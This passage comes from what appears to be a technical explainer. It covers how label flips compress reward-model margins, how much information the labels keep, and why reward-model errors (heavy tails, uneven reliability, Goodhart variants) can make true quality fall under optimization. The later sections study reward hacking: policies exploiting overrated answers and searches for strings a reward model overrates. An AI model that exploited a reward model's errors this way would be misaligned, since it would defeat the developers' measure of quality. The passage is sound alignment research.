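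*Misclassification of the Dependent Variable in a Discrete-Response Setting* (Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton, 1998) uses this model to study the problem. Misclassification shrinks all differences in probability by the factor $1-\alpha_0-\alpha_1$. But a logistic regression estimates differences in log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of a 1 to the probability of a 0), which don't all shrink equally.

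A survey might ask people in two industries whether they still have the same job as a year ago. The table shows the difference in log-odds between the industries when the survey misrecords a fixed share of answers in both directions.

| True shares still in the same job | No errors | 2% misrecorded | 10% misrecorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% and 60% | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.65 |
| 90% and 98% | 1.69 | 1.17 | 0.51 |

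With 2% of answers wrong, the estimate falls by about 4% in the top row and 31% in the bottom row. When nearly everyone has kept their job, a few false reports of job changes make up a large share of all reported changes. This helps explain why Hausman and colleagues found substantial bias in simulations with as little as 2% misclassification. It also means no single reliability figure can correct a logistic slope for wrong outcomes.

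Statisticians can correct for misclassification without repeated measurements, though. Random misclassification makes the recorded probabilities level off at $\alpha_0$ and $1-\alpha_1$ instead of 0 and 1. A model can use these limits to estimate both error rates along with the slope, provided that $\alpha_0 + \alpha_1$ is below 1. (Above 1, the recorded categories are negatively correlated with the true ones.) In US survey data on job changes, this method estimated an error rate of 6% for people who had stayed in their jobs and 31% for those who had changed. A method with weaker assumptions estimated 4% and 40%.

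The leveling off is hard to see unless the data include cases where the true outcome is nearly certain. The simple formula also assumes the error rates are the same for everyone. *Misclassification in Binary Choice Models* derives the bias when these rates vary with the predictors, as they would if people in one industry were more likely to misremember when they started their job.

### Classical and Berkson error

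So far, the measurement has been the truth plus an independent error, which statisticians call classical error. Sometimes it is the other way round, and the truth is the measurement plus an independent error:

$$\text{classical: } W = X + U,\ U \text{ independent of } X \qquad \text{Berkson: } X = W + U,\ U \text{ independent of } W$$

The second type is named after Joseph Berkson, a biostatistician who described it in 1950. For example, a lab worker might set a pipette to deliver 5 milliliters, but the amount that reaches the test tube varies around 5. Predictions can also have Berkson error. *Berkson measurement error in epidemiology* (Freedman, 2021) gives the example of an equation that predicts how much energy people burn at rest from their age, sex and weight. People with the same predicted value differ in ways the equation doesn't include, so their true values scatter around the prediction.

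Berkson error in a predictor doesn't flatten a linear slope. Substituting $X = W + U$ into the regression gives $Y = \beta_0 + \beta W + (\beta U + e)$, and the term in brackets is unrelated to $W$, so it only adds scatter. In the outcome, the effects are reversed:

| Where the error is | Classical error | Berkson error |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor | Slope too flat | Slope correct on average |
| Continuous outcome | Slope correct on average | Slope too flat |

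In one of Freedman's examples, intakes predicted from a food questionnaire were used to compare women's potassium intake per calorie. Women with postgraduate education seemed to consume 6% more than women who had finished only high school, while an unbiased estimate put the difference at 22%. The first figure was too small because predicted intakes vary much less than true ones. A correction for Berkson error gave 30%, which is closer but somewhat too high.

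All four entries in the table assume the error is nondifferential, meaning that once the true value is known, the measurement carries no further information about the other variable. Medical studies violate this assumption when patients try harder to remember past exposures than healthy people do. The error in the reported exposure is then related to the illness, and the estimated effect can be too large, too small or of the wrong sign.

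### Two ways to correct for it

Regression calibration replaces each noisy measurement with an estimate of the true value given that measurement, $E(X \mid W)$, and then runs the usual analysis. This turns classical error into Berkson error, which is harmless in a linear predictor. In a simple linear regression, this means dividing the slope by λ. The method requires either a subsample with true values or repeated measurements with independent errors. Researchers who have neither can assume an error variance and check how much the answer changes under other assumptions. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* discusses this approach. The error must also be nondifferential. For logistic regression the method is only approximate, although Keogh and White report that it often performs well.

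Tribbia (2026), in *Identifying Model Quality Effects on User Engagement*, tested dividing by the reliability λ on simulated data from an AI product. The true effect of model quality on users' activity was 1.0 in log-odds, and the uncorrected estimate was 0.876. Dividing by an estimated λ of 0.861 gave 1.017. Tribbia built the simulation, so this result mainly confirms that the correction works when its assumptions roughly hold.

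When reliability is low, correcting for attenuation also magnifies any other error in the estimate. Carroll and Ruppert describe a study of saturated fat and breast cancer in which the uncorrected logistic slope was −0.97, as if fat were protective. Calibration changed it to −4.67, with a 95% interval from −10.37 to −1.38. But the uncorrected slope depended heavily on the three women with the highest recorded fat intake, none of whom had cancer. Counting those three as cases would have shrunk it to −0.53.

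The other method, SIMEX (short for simulation-extrapolation), starts by making the data worse. Researchers add artificial error to the measurements, recompute the estimate, and repeat this with increasing amounts of error. They fit a curve to the results and extend it back to the point of no error. Suppose $X$ has variance 1, the error has variance 0.5, and the true slope is 1:

| Total error variance | Expected slope |
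|---|---|
| 0.5 (original data) | 0.67 |
| 1.0 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.40 |
| 0 (extended with a straight line through the first two points) | 0.83 |
| 0 (extended with a quadratic through all three points) | 0.90 |

The quadratic recovers most but not all of the lost slope. Stefanski and Cook (1993), in *Simulation-Extrapolation*, note that quadratics tend to correct too little and stress that an exact correction requires knowing both the original error variance and the right form of curve. Experiments that flip additional preference labels resemble the first half of SIMEX, but extrapolating their results to clean labels would require knowing how noisy the original labels were.

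Less is known about which correction works best when the model is flexible. Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues are still designing a blinded comparison of corrections for curved relationships (*Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*, 2026). These relationships are far simpler than anything a reward model learns.

### Where reward models fit

A reward model's training data records the predictors, which are the text of the prompt and the two answers, exactly. The errors are in the outcome, which is binary, so the misclassification formula is a better starting point than λ, with the Bradley–Terry curve as $F$. If the order of the answers is random and each label has the same chance ε of being flipped, both error rates equal ε. The amount of shrinkage depends on the margin, just as it depended on the true shares in the job survey, so a flip rate of 25% doesn't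 mean that learned margins are 75% of their correct size.

Labels that follow the Bradley–Terry model, like those in Aouad and colleagues' simulation, don't count as misclassified here, even when they contradict the true ranking, because the training loss already accounts for them. With enough such labels, a sufficiently flexible reward model would still learn the correct margins, but added random clicking would bias those margins. Two datasets with the same flip rate can therefore produce quite different reward models. If annotators' mistakes depend on length or tone, the error rates vary with the predictors, and the simple formula no longer holds.

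During optimization, the learned reward becomes the measurement $W$, the true reward is $X$, and the developer favors answers with high $W$. Suppose the error is classical, both $X$ and $U$ are normally distributed, and λ = 0.7. An answer that scores 3 points above average then has an expected true reward only 2.1 points above average, and the other 0.9 is error. If the error were of the Berkson type, the expected true reward would be the full 3 points above average. Under these assumptions, expected true reward keeps rising with the score in both cases, so neither type of error explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured.

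Learned rewards probably contain both types of error. A reward model is a kind of prediction equation, and as with the energy equation, true quality varies around its score because the model ignores some aspects of quality. The model also learned from a limited number of noisy labels, so training it on a fresh set would give the same answer a different score. This variation is closer to classical error. Random label noise can therefore bias the margins in training and add error to the scores that developers later optimize. Collecting more labels reduces the added error but not the bias.

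A reliability estimated on one set of answers may also not apply to another. Carroll and Ruppert compare two groups who answered the same diet questionnaire, one of nurses around Boston and one drawn from across the United States. The errors were nearly the same size in both groups, but true diets varied much more in the national sample. Their figures imply a reliability of about 0.53 for the nurses and 0.74 for the national sample. Suppose a reward model's scoring error has a variance of 0.25 and true reward has a variance of 1 across the original language model's answers, so λ is 0.8. If optimization leaves only answers of similar quality, with a true reward variance of 0.1, λ falls to 0.29 even though the scoring errors are no larger.

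The errors in the proxy reward may also stop averaging zero. Overrated and underrated answers from the original model can balance out, but optimization favors the overrated ones. When a developer compares the original and optimized models by proxy reward, the error in the score is therefore related to which model wrote the answer. This is differential error, and a correction based on how reliable the scores were for the original model's answers can't remove it.

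## What random label flips do to a fitted reward model

Random flips shrink the margins between the scores a reward model gives to different answers, especially the large margins, and make each label less informative. Collecting more labels can make up for the lost information but not the smaller margins. Test accuracy, the figure developers usually report, reflects only part of the damage because the model still scores the better answer higher in most comparisons.

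### How flips compress the margins

Suppose annotators' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the dataset then records the opposite choice with probability ε. An answer with a true margin of Δ over its rival can win a label in two ways. Either the annotator chose it and the record is right, or the annotator chose the rival and the record is wrong:

$$P = (1-\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big) = (1-2\varepsilon)\,\sigma(\Delta) + \varepsilon$$

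This is the misclassification formula with both error rates equal to ε, and *Provably Robust DPO* (Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, 2024) starts from it to design a training loss for noisy labels. When ε is below 0.5, P rises with Δ and equals 0.5 at a tie, so the better answer still wins most of its recorded comparisons. At ε = 0.5 the labels are coin tosses, and above that they favor the worse answer.

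The Bradley–Terry loss makes no allowance for flips. With unlimited labels on a single pair, the fitted margin is simply the log-odds of P:

$$\tilde\Delta = \log\frac{P}{1-P} = \log\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,e^{\Delta}+\varepsilon}{\varepsilon\, e^{\Delta}+1-\varepsilon}$$

When the true reward margin Δ is near zero, the fitted margin is about (1−2ε)Δ, where ε is the probability that a label is flipped. As Δ grows, the fitted margin levels off at log((1−ε)/ε), because even a flawless answer loses a share ε of its recorded comparisons. With ε = 0.25, true margins of 1, 2 and 3 become about 0.47, 0.80 and 0.98, and the ceiling is 1.10. The first point of true margin therefore adds about 0.47 to the fitted margin, while the third adds only about 0.17.

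The shrunken margins also don't add up. Suppose answer B is better than A by 1, and C is better than B by 2, so C is better than A by 3. After the flips, the first two margins sum to 1.27, but the labels comparing A and C directly imply 0.98. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so its margins have to add up, and no set of scores can match all three. What it learns depends on which pairs the annotators compared:

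| Pairs compared | B over A (true margin 1) | C over B (true margin 2) | C over A (true margin 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A–B and B–C | 0.47 | 0.80 | 1.27 |
| A–B and A–C | 0.47 | 0.51 | 0.98 |
| B–C and A–C | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.98 |
| All three, equally often | 0.38 | 0.70 | 1.09 |

In the first row, the margin between A and C exceeds the ceiling of 1.10, but that ceiling strictly applies only to the margin implied by labels on a single pair. In the third row, B's lead over A almost disappears.

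Flips can even reverse the order of two answers that nobody compared directly. If the first row also had an answer D that was better than A by 5, and annotators compared D only with A, D's fitted lead over A would be 1.08. That is less than C's 1.27, so the reward model would score C higher even though D is better by 2. More labels on the same pairs wouldn't fix this, but comparing every pair equally often would, because a Bradley–Terry fit then ranks answers by total wins, and a better answer is more likely to beat each rival. Real reward models also combine evidence across prompts, which probably makes such reversals less common.

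Under some conditions, random flips only shrink the rewards. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, consider a reward that is a weighted sum of features. If flips are independent of the features, and the feature differences between answers are spread symmetrically in all directions, the fitted weights are too small but in the right proportions. With enough labels, such a model would rank every pair correctly. Real features are unlikely to be that symmetric, so this result is better treated as an approximation.

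### What compression does to optimization

Best-of-n only uses the order of the scores. If flips multiplied every reward by 0.5, it would pick exactly the same answers.

Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty of weight κ does respond to the scale, because the best policy reweights answers by $e^{r/\kappa}$. If flips multiply the reward by $s$, then

$$e^{sr/\kappa} = e^{r/(\kappa/s)}$$

so halving the reward has the same effect as doubling the penalty. With κ = 0.5, an answer that is better than its rival by 2 becomes about 55 times more likely relative to that rival. If 25% flips reduce the margin to 0.80, it becomes only about 5 times more likely.

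A developer who switches to noisier labels and leaves κ unchanged will therefore get a policy that has moved less from the original model. This could make noise seem to protect against overoptimization. Gao and colleagues found that the KL penalty acted like early stopping, so a policy trained on noisy labels might show less overoptimization only because it had been optimized less. Comparing clean and noisy reward models at the same KL divergence, rather than the same κ, separates the effect of noise from the effect of less optimization.

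Many developers rescale rewards before training, which corrects uniform shrinkage but can't undo uneven shrinkage. A true margin of 3 is three times a true margin of 1, but the corresponding fitted margins, 0.98 and 0.47, differ by a factor of only 2.1. The reward model still scores an excellent answer above a decent one, but that gap is too small relative to the gap between a decent answer and a mediocre one.

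An experiment by Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, suggests that how widely a reward model separates answers can matter. They altered a gold reward so that it separated answers less but still ranked them all correctly. They put this altered reward and five ordinary reward models on the same scale, then trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model against each. The ordinary reward models ranked only 59% to 66% of pairs of the language model's own answers correctly, but the variance of their rewards across those answers was 3 to 6 times larger. Training against the altered reward raised the original gold reward more slowly than training against less accurate reward models.

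Razin and colleagues also proved that, as the variance shrinks, the time needed for a given improvement grows at least as fast as the variance to the power −1/3. Their result is about the speed of training. When they trained for longer against the ordinary reward models, the gold reward leveled off sooner and sometimes fell. They didn't flip any labels either, so the experiment shows that compression can slow learning, but not how much compression a realistic flip rate would cause.

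### How much information is left

Statisticians measure how much a label reveals about a margin by its Fisher information, which is the squared slope of the label's probability divided by the label's variance. For flipped labels this is

$$I(\Delta) = \frac{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\big[\sigma(\Delta)(1-\sigma(\Delta))\big]^2}{P(1-P)}$$

When two responses have equal reward, the probability P that a label favors the first is one half, with or without flips. Randomly flipping a fraction ε of the labels therefore changes only the slope of P at that point, and the information each label gives about the reward difference is multiplied by (1−2ε)². With 25% flips, 100,000 labels give about as much information about close pairs as 25,000 clean ones would.

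| Flip rate | Small margins shrink to | Ceiling on a pair's log-odds | Information left near a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80% | 2.20 | 64% |
| 20% | 60% | 1.39 | 36% |
| 25% | 50% | 1.10 | 25% |
| 30% | 40% | 0.85 | 16% |
| 40% | 20% | 0.41 | 4% |

Random flips remove a larger share of the information from clear-cut pairs. At a margin of 3, only about 6% of the information remains when 25% of labels are flipped. Annotators who follow the Bradley–Terry model rarely prefer the worse answer in such a pair, and the frequency with which they do indicates the size of the margin. Random flips add so many false preferences for the worse answer that the genuine ones are hard to detect.

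Chowdhury and colleagues derive the same factor in a different way. They use a loss that corrects for a known flip rate ε, and their guarantee on the trained policy requires roughly 1/(1−2ε)² times as many labels as it would with clean data.

Estimates of the flip rate in HH-RLHF range from about 15% to 37%. If all of those errors were random flips, each label would carry 49% of the information in a clean one at the low estimate and 7% at the high estimate. The true loss is probably smaller than the 37% estimate implies, since many of the errors are presumably ordinary disagreements about close pairs.

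Losing three quarters of the information may still have little effect on the optimized model. If peak gold reward grows with √log M, where M is the number of labels, as Aouad and colleagues found, then cutting the labels from 300,000 to 75,000 loses only about a fifth of the reward gained by increasing them from 600 to 300,000.

Luo and colleagues ran a simulation that separates the effect of lost information from the effect of compression. They fitted an ordinary logistic regression, which amounts to a Bradley–Terry reward model with fixed features, to between 2,000 and 8,000 comparisons. The relative error below is the distance between the fitted and true weights, divided by the length of the true weights. The last row shows what the error would be if the only effect of flips were to shrink every weight by the near-tie factor.

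| Flip rate | 0% | 10% | 20% | 30% | 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relative error | 0.162 | 0.364 | 0.563 | 0.728 | 0.872 |
| Near-tie shrinkage alone | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 |

The measured errors are higher than the last row because large margins shrink by more than small ones, and because the samples were finite.

The angle between the fitted and true weights measures how well the model captures the features' relative importance. It averaged 8.6 degrees with clean labels and 21.9 degrees across the four flip rates. When Luo and colleagues used a likelihood that allows for flips, the angle only fell to 21.4 degrees, but the average relative error fell from 0.632 to 0.385 because the new likelihood corrected much of the error in the weights' scale.

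This is expected if the errors in direction come from too little information. Sampling error grows with the inverse square root of the information, so for pairs near a tie it should grow by a factor of 1/(1−2ε), which averages about 2.6 over the four flip rates, and the angle grew by a factor of 2.55. The close agreement is partly luck, because many of the simulated pairs weren't near ties.

### Why Bradley–Terry errors are different

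If annotators follow the Bradley–Terry model, the rate of their "errors" indicates the margin, or difference in reward, between two answers. If 55% of annotators prefer an answer, its margin is about 0.2, and if 95% do, its margin is about 3. Deterministic labels like those of Gao and colleagues are identical in the two cases.

Deterministic labels don't determine the scale of the rewards, because once a reward model ranks every training pair correctly, scaling up all of its scores always lowers the loss. Luo and colleagues similarly argue that when labels have Bradley–Terry noise, clear-cut pairs show which features matter, and only close calls, where annotators make mistakes, reveal the scale.

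Noisier annotators aren't equivalent to random flips either. In the simulation from *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, the chance of a correct label is σ(bΔ) for a margin of size Δ. Lowering $b$ from 1 to 0.5 halves every fitted margin and doesn't impose a ceiling, so the margins still add up. Near a tie it does the same damage as 25% flips, but the two kinds of noise diverge as the margin grows:

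| True margin | Fitted margin, b = 0.5 | Fitted margin, 25% flips | Information left, b = 0.5 | Information left, 25% flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.47 | 30% | 21% |
| 2 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 47% | 12% |
| 3 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 83% | 6% |

An experimenter could also flip deterministic labels at random with probability ε. Every pair then has log-odds of log((1−ε)/ε). This gives the rewards a finite scale, but the labels still contain no information about the size of any margin. Two experiments that both report "25% noise" can therefore differ considerably, depending on whether they started from deterministic or sampled labels.

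A single label isn't enough to tell which kind of error produced it. Luo and colleagues show that even someone who knew the true margin, and thought a flip was as likely as not, would have a $1/(1+e^{|\Delta|})$ chance of misjudging whether the label had been flipped. That chance is 50% at a tie, 27% at a margin of 1 and 5% at a margin of 3.

### What experiments on reward models found

In an early test on real preference data, Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024, *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*) randomly flipped labels in four public datasets and trained reward models with 350 million to 7 billion parameters, all now several generations old. With 30% of the labels flipped, the reward models kept 78.9% to 95.4% of the accuracy they reached with the original labels, and at least 88% in 14 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset. Performance on RewardBench, a standard set of test pairs for reward models,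 was also fairly stable until 30% to 40% of labels were flipped. Shen and colleagues called the datasets "extremely noise invariant".

That description understates the damage, because guessing already gets half the pairs right. If a reward model's clean accuracy were 70%, keeping 95.4% of it would leave about 67%, while keeping 78.9% would leave about 55%. In the latter case, the model would have lost about three quarters of its advantage over guessing.

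The lowest figure, 78.9%, came from a 7-billion-parameter model trained on HH-RLHF, whose labels were already noisy. To combine independent rounds of flips, multiply their values of 1−2ε, where ε is the flip rate in each round. If HH-RLHF starts with a flip rate of 24.5%, flipping another 30% gives 0.51 × 0.4 ≈ 0.20, which corresponds to a total flip rate of about 40%.

Shen and colleagues also found that as they flipped more labels, the predicted probability that the better answer would win moved toward 0.5, consistent with the compression of margins. This happened sooner for HH-RLHF than for UltraFeedback, and they suggest that HH-RLHF had more noise from the start.

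Random flips improved calibration, meaning how well predicted probabilities match actual frequencies. For a reward model trained on UltraFeedback, the average calibration error fell from 0.183 with the original labels to 0.086 with 30% flips. Presumably the original model was overconfident on the test pairs and the flips happened to counteract this. The lower error doesn't mean the noisy model was better, because, as Shen and colleagues point out, a model that always predicts 0.5 would have a calibration error of zero.

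Theory also predicts that accuracy can survive a lot of random noise. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyzes inputs that form two clusters, where the correct reply depends on the cluster. If the clusters are tight and far enough apart, the trained model's error rate stays close to zero until the flip rate ε is nearly one half. The gap between that threshold and one half shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log N/N}$, where N is the number of labels. When the clusters are looser, the number of labels needed for a low error rate grows at least as fast as 1/(1−2ε)², up to logarithmic factors.

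Im and Li tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B to agree or disagree with statements expressing a particular attitude. For one attitude, the model's internal representations of the two kinds of statement were about 3.6 times as far apart as for another. Accuracy held up at higher flip rates for the first attitude than for the second, where the decline was nearly linear once it began. This may help explain why some of Shen and colleagues' datasets tolerated more flips than others, although telling two kinds of short statement apart is much easier than judging open-ended answers.

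Im and Li's theory also covers Bradley–Terry noise, with essentially the same results after they convert it to an equivalent flip rate. But their error measure counts only whether the preferred reply scores higher, so it doesn't capture the differences in margins that separate the two kinds of noise. The conversion also assumes that the inputs cluster tightly, whereas pairs of chatbot answers probably vary much more in how hard they are to judge.

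### Why test accuracy misses the damage

Accuracy depends only on the sign of each margin, whereas label flips mainly change its size. With symmetric features, the share of pairs that a model ranks wrongly is its angle error divided by 180 degrees. In the simulation by Luo and colleagues, the increase in angle error from 8.6 to 21.9 degrees therefore lowers accuracy from about 95% to 88%, while the relative error in the weights almost quadruples, from 0.162 to 0.632. Wu also found that flipping training labels affects margins and accuracy differently.

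Noise in the test labels also makes the loss of accuracy look smaller than it is. If 24.5% of the labels are wrong at random, a perfect reward model scores 75.5%, and a drop in true accuracy from 90% to 80% appears as a drop from about 70% to 65%.

The loss on clean held-out pairs is more sensitive than accuracy. A reward model whose margins never exceed 1.10 has a loss of at least 0.29 per label, even if it ranks every pair correctly. But the loss also penalizes uniform shrinkage of the scores, which doesn't change which response best-of-n selects. A fairer comparison would first multiply each model's scores by the constant that minimizes its loss, much as Gao and colleagues rescaled their proxies.

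Even that comparison uses pairs like those in the training data, so it can miss the few unusual, overrated answers that optimization will find.

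## Which reward errors make true quality fall under optimization

Under optimization, some errors in a reward model only make the gold reward rise less than the proxy reward, while others make the gold reward fall. Which of these happens depends mainly on how extreme the largest errors are and which answers have them. The simplest kind of random error can't make the gold reward fall, so label noise can do so only if it causes another kind of error in the learned reward.

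Some errors do no harm. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out, for example, that overrating every answer by the same amount leaves their order unchanged.

### Why simple noise can't cause a decline

Suppose the proxy reward is the gold reward $X$ plus an error $Z$, where both are normally distributed, average zero and are independent of each other. The expected gold reward of an answer with proxy reward $c$ is

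$$E[X \mid X+Z=c] = \lambda c$$

where λ is the proxy's reliability, the share of its variance that comes from the gold reward. Gao and colleagues derive this from standard properties of normal distributions. To see why it holds, take the quantity $X - \lambda(X+Z)$, which is the part of the gold reward that the formula leaves out. Its covariance with the proxy is $\mathrm{Var}(X) - \lambda(\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z))$, which is zero. Jointly normal variables with zero covariance are independent, so this remainder averages zero at every proxy score, and only λc is left.

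Suppose the gold reward and the error both have variance 1. Then λ = 0.5 and the proxy has a standard deviation of 1.41. The highest of 100 normal draws is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so best-of-100 raises the proxy reward by 3.55 and the gold reward by 1.77. A perfect reward model would raise the gold reward by 2.51. The noisy one needs about 3,000 draws to match that, 30 times as many. The proxy reward also overstates the improvement by a factor of two, but the gold reward always keeps rising on average with more draws.

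The formula assumes that an answer's error is unrelated to its gold reward, that errors are normally distributed, and that they have the same spread for every answer. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, keep everything normal but let the error correlate with the gold reward. If $C$ is their covariance, λ in the formula becomes

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)+C}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)+2C}$$

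The slope of gold reward on proxy reward is positive whenever the errors vary less than the gold reward. It can be negative if the errors vary more and bad answers get much too high a score. For example, a gold variance of 1, an error variance of 4 and a covariance of −1.5 between them give a slope of −0.25. The proxy is then negatively correlated with quality, so optimization does harm from the second draw onward. The relation is a straight line in either case, so correlation alone can't explain a gold reward that first rises and then falls.

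Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, among answers above a high enough score, the correlation between proxy and gold reward approaches zero even while the gold reward keeps rising. A developer who finds almost no correlation among the top-scoring answers therefore can't conclude that optimization has become harmful.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if extreme values become rarer more slowly than under any exponential curve. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, worked out how true quality changes as the minimum score for keeping an answer rises. In the first three rows, the error is independent of quality.

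| True quality | Error | True quality as the threshold rises |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | Keeps rising |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Exponential | Rises, then levels off |
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | Power law | Rises, then falls back to the original average |
| Never above 0, with no lower limit | Power law, with heavier tails for worse answers | Eventually falls without limit |

With exponential errors, each increase in the score threshold eventually removes equal shares of the good and mediocre answers, so their proportions stop changing. With power-law errors, a very high score almost always comes from a huge error. Since the error is unrelated to quality, answers selected for their errors are of average quality. True quality therefore falls back to its level before optimization, but no lower.

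True quality can fall even when the typical error is tiny. In El-Mhamdi and Hoang's example of the third row, the standard deviation of the errors was 1/256 that of quality. But how soon the harm begins depends on the distribution of quality. When they gave quality a power-law tail too, but a thinner one than the error's, proxy and quality became negatively correlated only among roughly the top one in 4 million.

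Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, studied what a KL penalty can do about heavy tails. They proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the original model, some policy has an average proxy reward as high as you like and a KL divergence as close to zero as you like. To construct one, choose a high score $t$ and raise the total probability of answers above it to $c/t$. Those answers add at least about $c$ to the average reward, and the KL divergence depends on how rare they were originally. With $c = 10$:

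| Original share of answers scoring above t | KL divergence, t = 1,000 | KL divergence, t = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| $1/t^3$ (heavy tail) | 0.15 nats | 0.0003 nats |
| $e^{-t}$ (light tail) | 9.9 nats | 10.0 nats |

At t = 1,000,000, the policy gives one of these extreme answers only once in 100,000 responses. With the heavy tail, its average proxy reward is about 15 points higher, but its average quality has hardly changed. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, although in the terms used here it is an extreme case of waste, since the gold reward doesn't fall. They note that training may well find a different high-scoring policy. By contrast, they also proved that when error and quality are independent and both light-tailed, quality grows without bound as the developer weakens the penalty, provided quality has no upper limit.

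To see which case applies in practice, Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. Starling's scores for 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model were approximately normal. Its scores for 30,000 strings of random tokens were harder to classify. They then searched for strings that Starling overrated. A policy that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and gain only 0.026 in reward, so it would not achieve the high reward at low KL divergence that the theorem allows when error is heavy-tailed. A stronger search might find more extreme scores, and both models are old. The test also measured the tails of the reward rather than of the error, though a heavy-tailed error would normally show up in the reward.

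In the later paper *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) replace the KL penalty with one based on Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in an answer's probability more heavily. They proved that capping the Rényi divergence limits how far the proxy reward can rise, even for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, and that the limit for best-of-n grows only as a power of log n. In experiments, they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model against a small reward model and used a stronger reward model as the gold standard. They made the training rewards heavy-tailed by raising them to powers as high as 10. Under a KL penalty, gold reward no longer rose steadily with proxy reward, while stronger Rényi penalties gave a smoother relation.

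Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that this is a stress test, because widely used open reward models look light-tailed on ordinary prompts. The guarantee covers only the proxy reward, so best-of-n can still select answers because the reward model overrates them, even while the proxy reward grows slowly. Raising rewards to a power doesn't change their order, so best-of-n would have picked the same answers without the heavy tails.

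Heavy tails are therefore probably not the main reason that gold reward falls in experiments. Independent heavy-tailed errors would also return quality only to its original level, whereas the garbled summaries that Stiennon and colleagues got from heavy optimization were presumably worse than the original model's. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the decline that Gao and colleagues found came from errors that depend on quality, although they don't rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

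### Uneven reliability

A reward model can be accurate for most answers and unreliable for a few. Suppose the gold rewards of 95% of answers follow a standard normal distribution, and the reward model scores these answers exactly. The other 5% are bad answers with a gold reward of −1, and their scores have normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 3.

By the usual measures this is a decent reward model. Its errors average zero in both groups and are uncorrelated with the gold reward. The proxy's correlation with the gold reward is 0.83, and its overall reliability is 0.69. If the selection formula applied, every extra draw would help. Numerical integration gives a different result:

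| n | Selected answers that are from the bad 5% | Average gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | −0.05 |
| 10 | 10% | 1.3 |
| 30 | 21% | 1.4 |
| 100 | 46% | 0.9 |
| 300 | 77% | −0.1 |
| 1,000 | 97% | −0.9 |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | −1.0 |

The bad answers score −1 on average, but their scores vary so much that they make up most of the highest-scoring answers. About 1 in 21 bad answers scores above 4, compared with 1 in 32,000 ordinary answers. Expected gold reward falls from 1.9 for an answer that scores 2.4 to −0.6 for one that scores 4.

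With enough draws, the gold reward approaches the average quality of the answers whose errors vary most. It ends up lower than it started only if those answers are worse than average. If they were excellent, heavy optimization would improve quality, but only because the most variable errors happened to fall on good answers. In a similar example by Kwa and colleagues, only answers of middling quality have errors, and the gold reward ends up back at the overall average.

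There is some evidence that they often are. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, studied math and coding tasks, where each answer is simply correct or incorrect. If scores are normal in both groups, accuracy rises and then falls when correct answers have the higher average score ($\mu_c > \mu_w$) but incorrect ones have the larger standard deviation ($\sigma_w > \sigma_c$). The best incorrect answer catches up with the best correct one after roughly $n^\star$ draws, where

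$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c-\mu_w}{\sigma_w-\sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With averages 2 points apart and standard deviations of 1 and 1.5, $n^\star$ is about 3,000. Raising the larger standard deviation to 1.7 lowers $n^\star$ to about 60.

Yano and colleagues then used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 problem and language model pairs. Correct answers had higher average scores, and incorrect ones often had more variable scores, with one Skywork reward model the main exception. Some of the extra variation may be legitimate, since a solution with one arithmetic slip and a page of nonsense both count as incorrect. But greater variation among incorrect answers is the pattern that would make true quality decline under optimization, and it appears in highly ranked reward models.

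The same analysis shows why ordinary accuracy tests do little to predict when optimization will lower true quality. Going from one draw to two helps whenever a correct answer outscores an incorrect one more than half the time, which is close to what test accuracy measures. Whether going from 1,000 draws to 10,000 helps depends on the extreme scores, which rarely appear in a test on ordinary pairs.

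The average and variance of the errors aren't enough to rule out harm either. In the last row of El-Mhamdi and Hoang's table, the errors average zero and have the same variance at every level of quality, and only the shape of their tails differs. But heavier tails aren't always worse. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, large errors occur mostly for low-quality answers, and quality falls toward its minimum faster when the errors have lighter tails.

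### Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart

Researchers often describe these problems using a taxonomy by Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Three of its four types matter here. (The fourth involves an agent that deliberately exploits the measure.)

Regressional Goodhart comes from simple noise, because selecting for a high score also selects for errors that raise the score. In extremal Goodhart, optimization reaches answers for which the usual relation between proxy and goal no longer holds. This can happen when the relation was learned from too little data or with too simple a model, or when the relation itself changes, as when the wind blows harder than a gauge can measure. Causal Goodhart occurs when someone raises the proxy by changing something that correlates with the goal but doesn't cause it.

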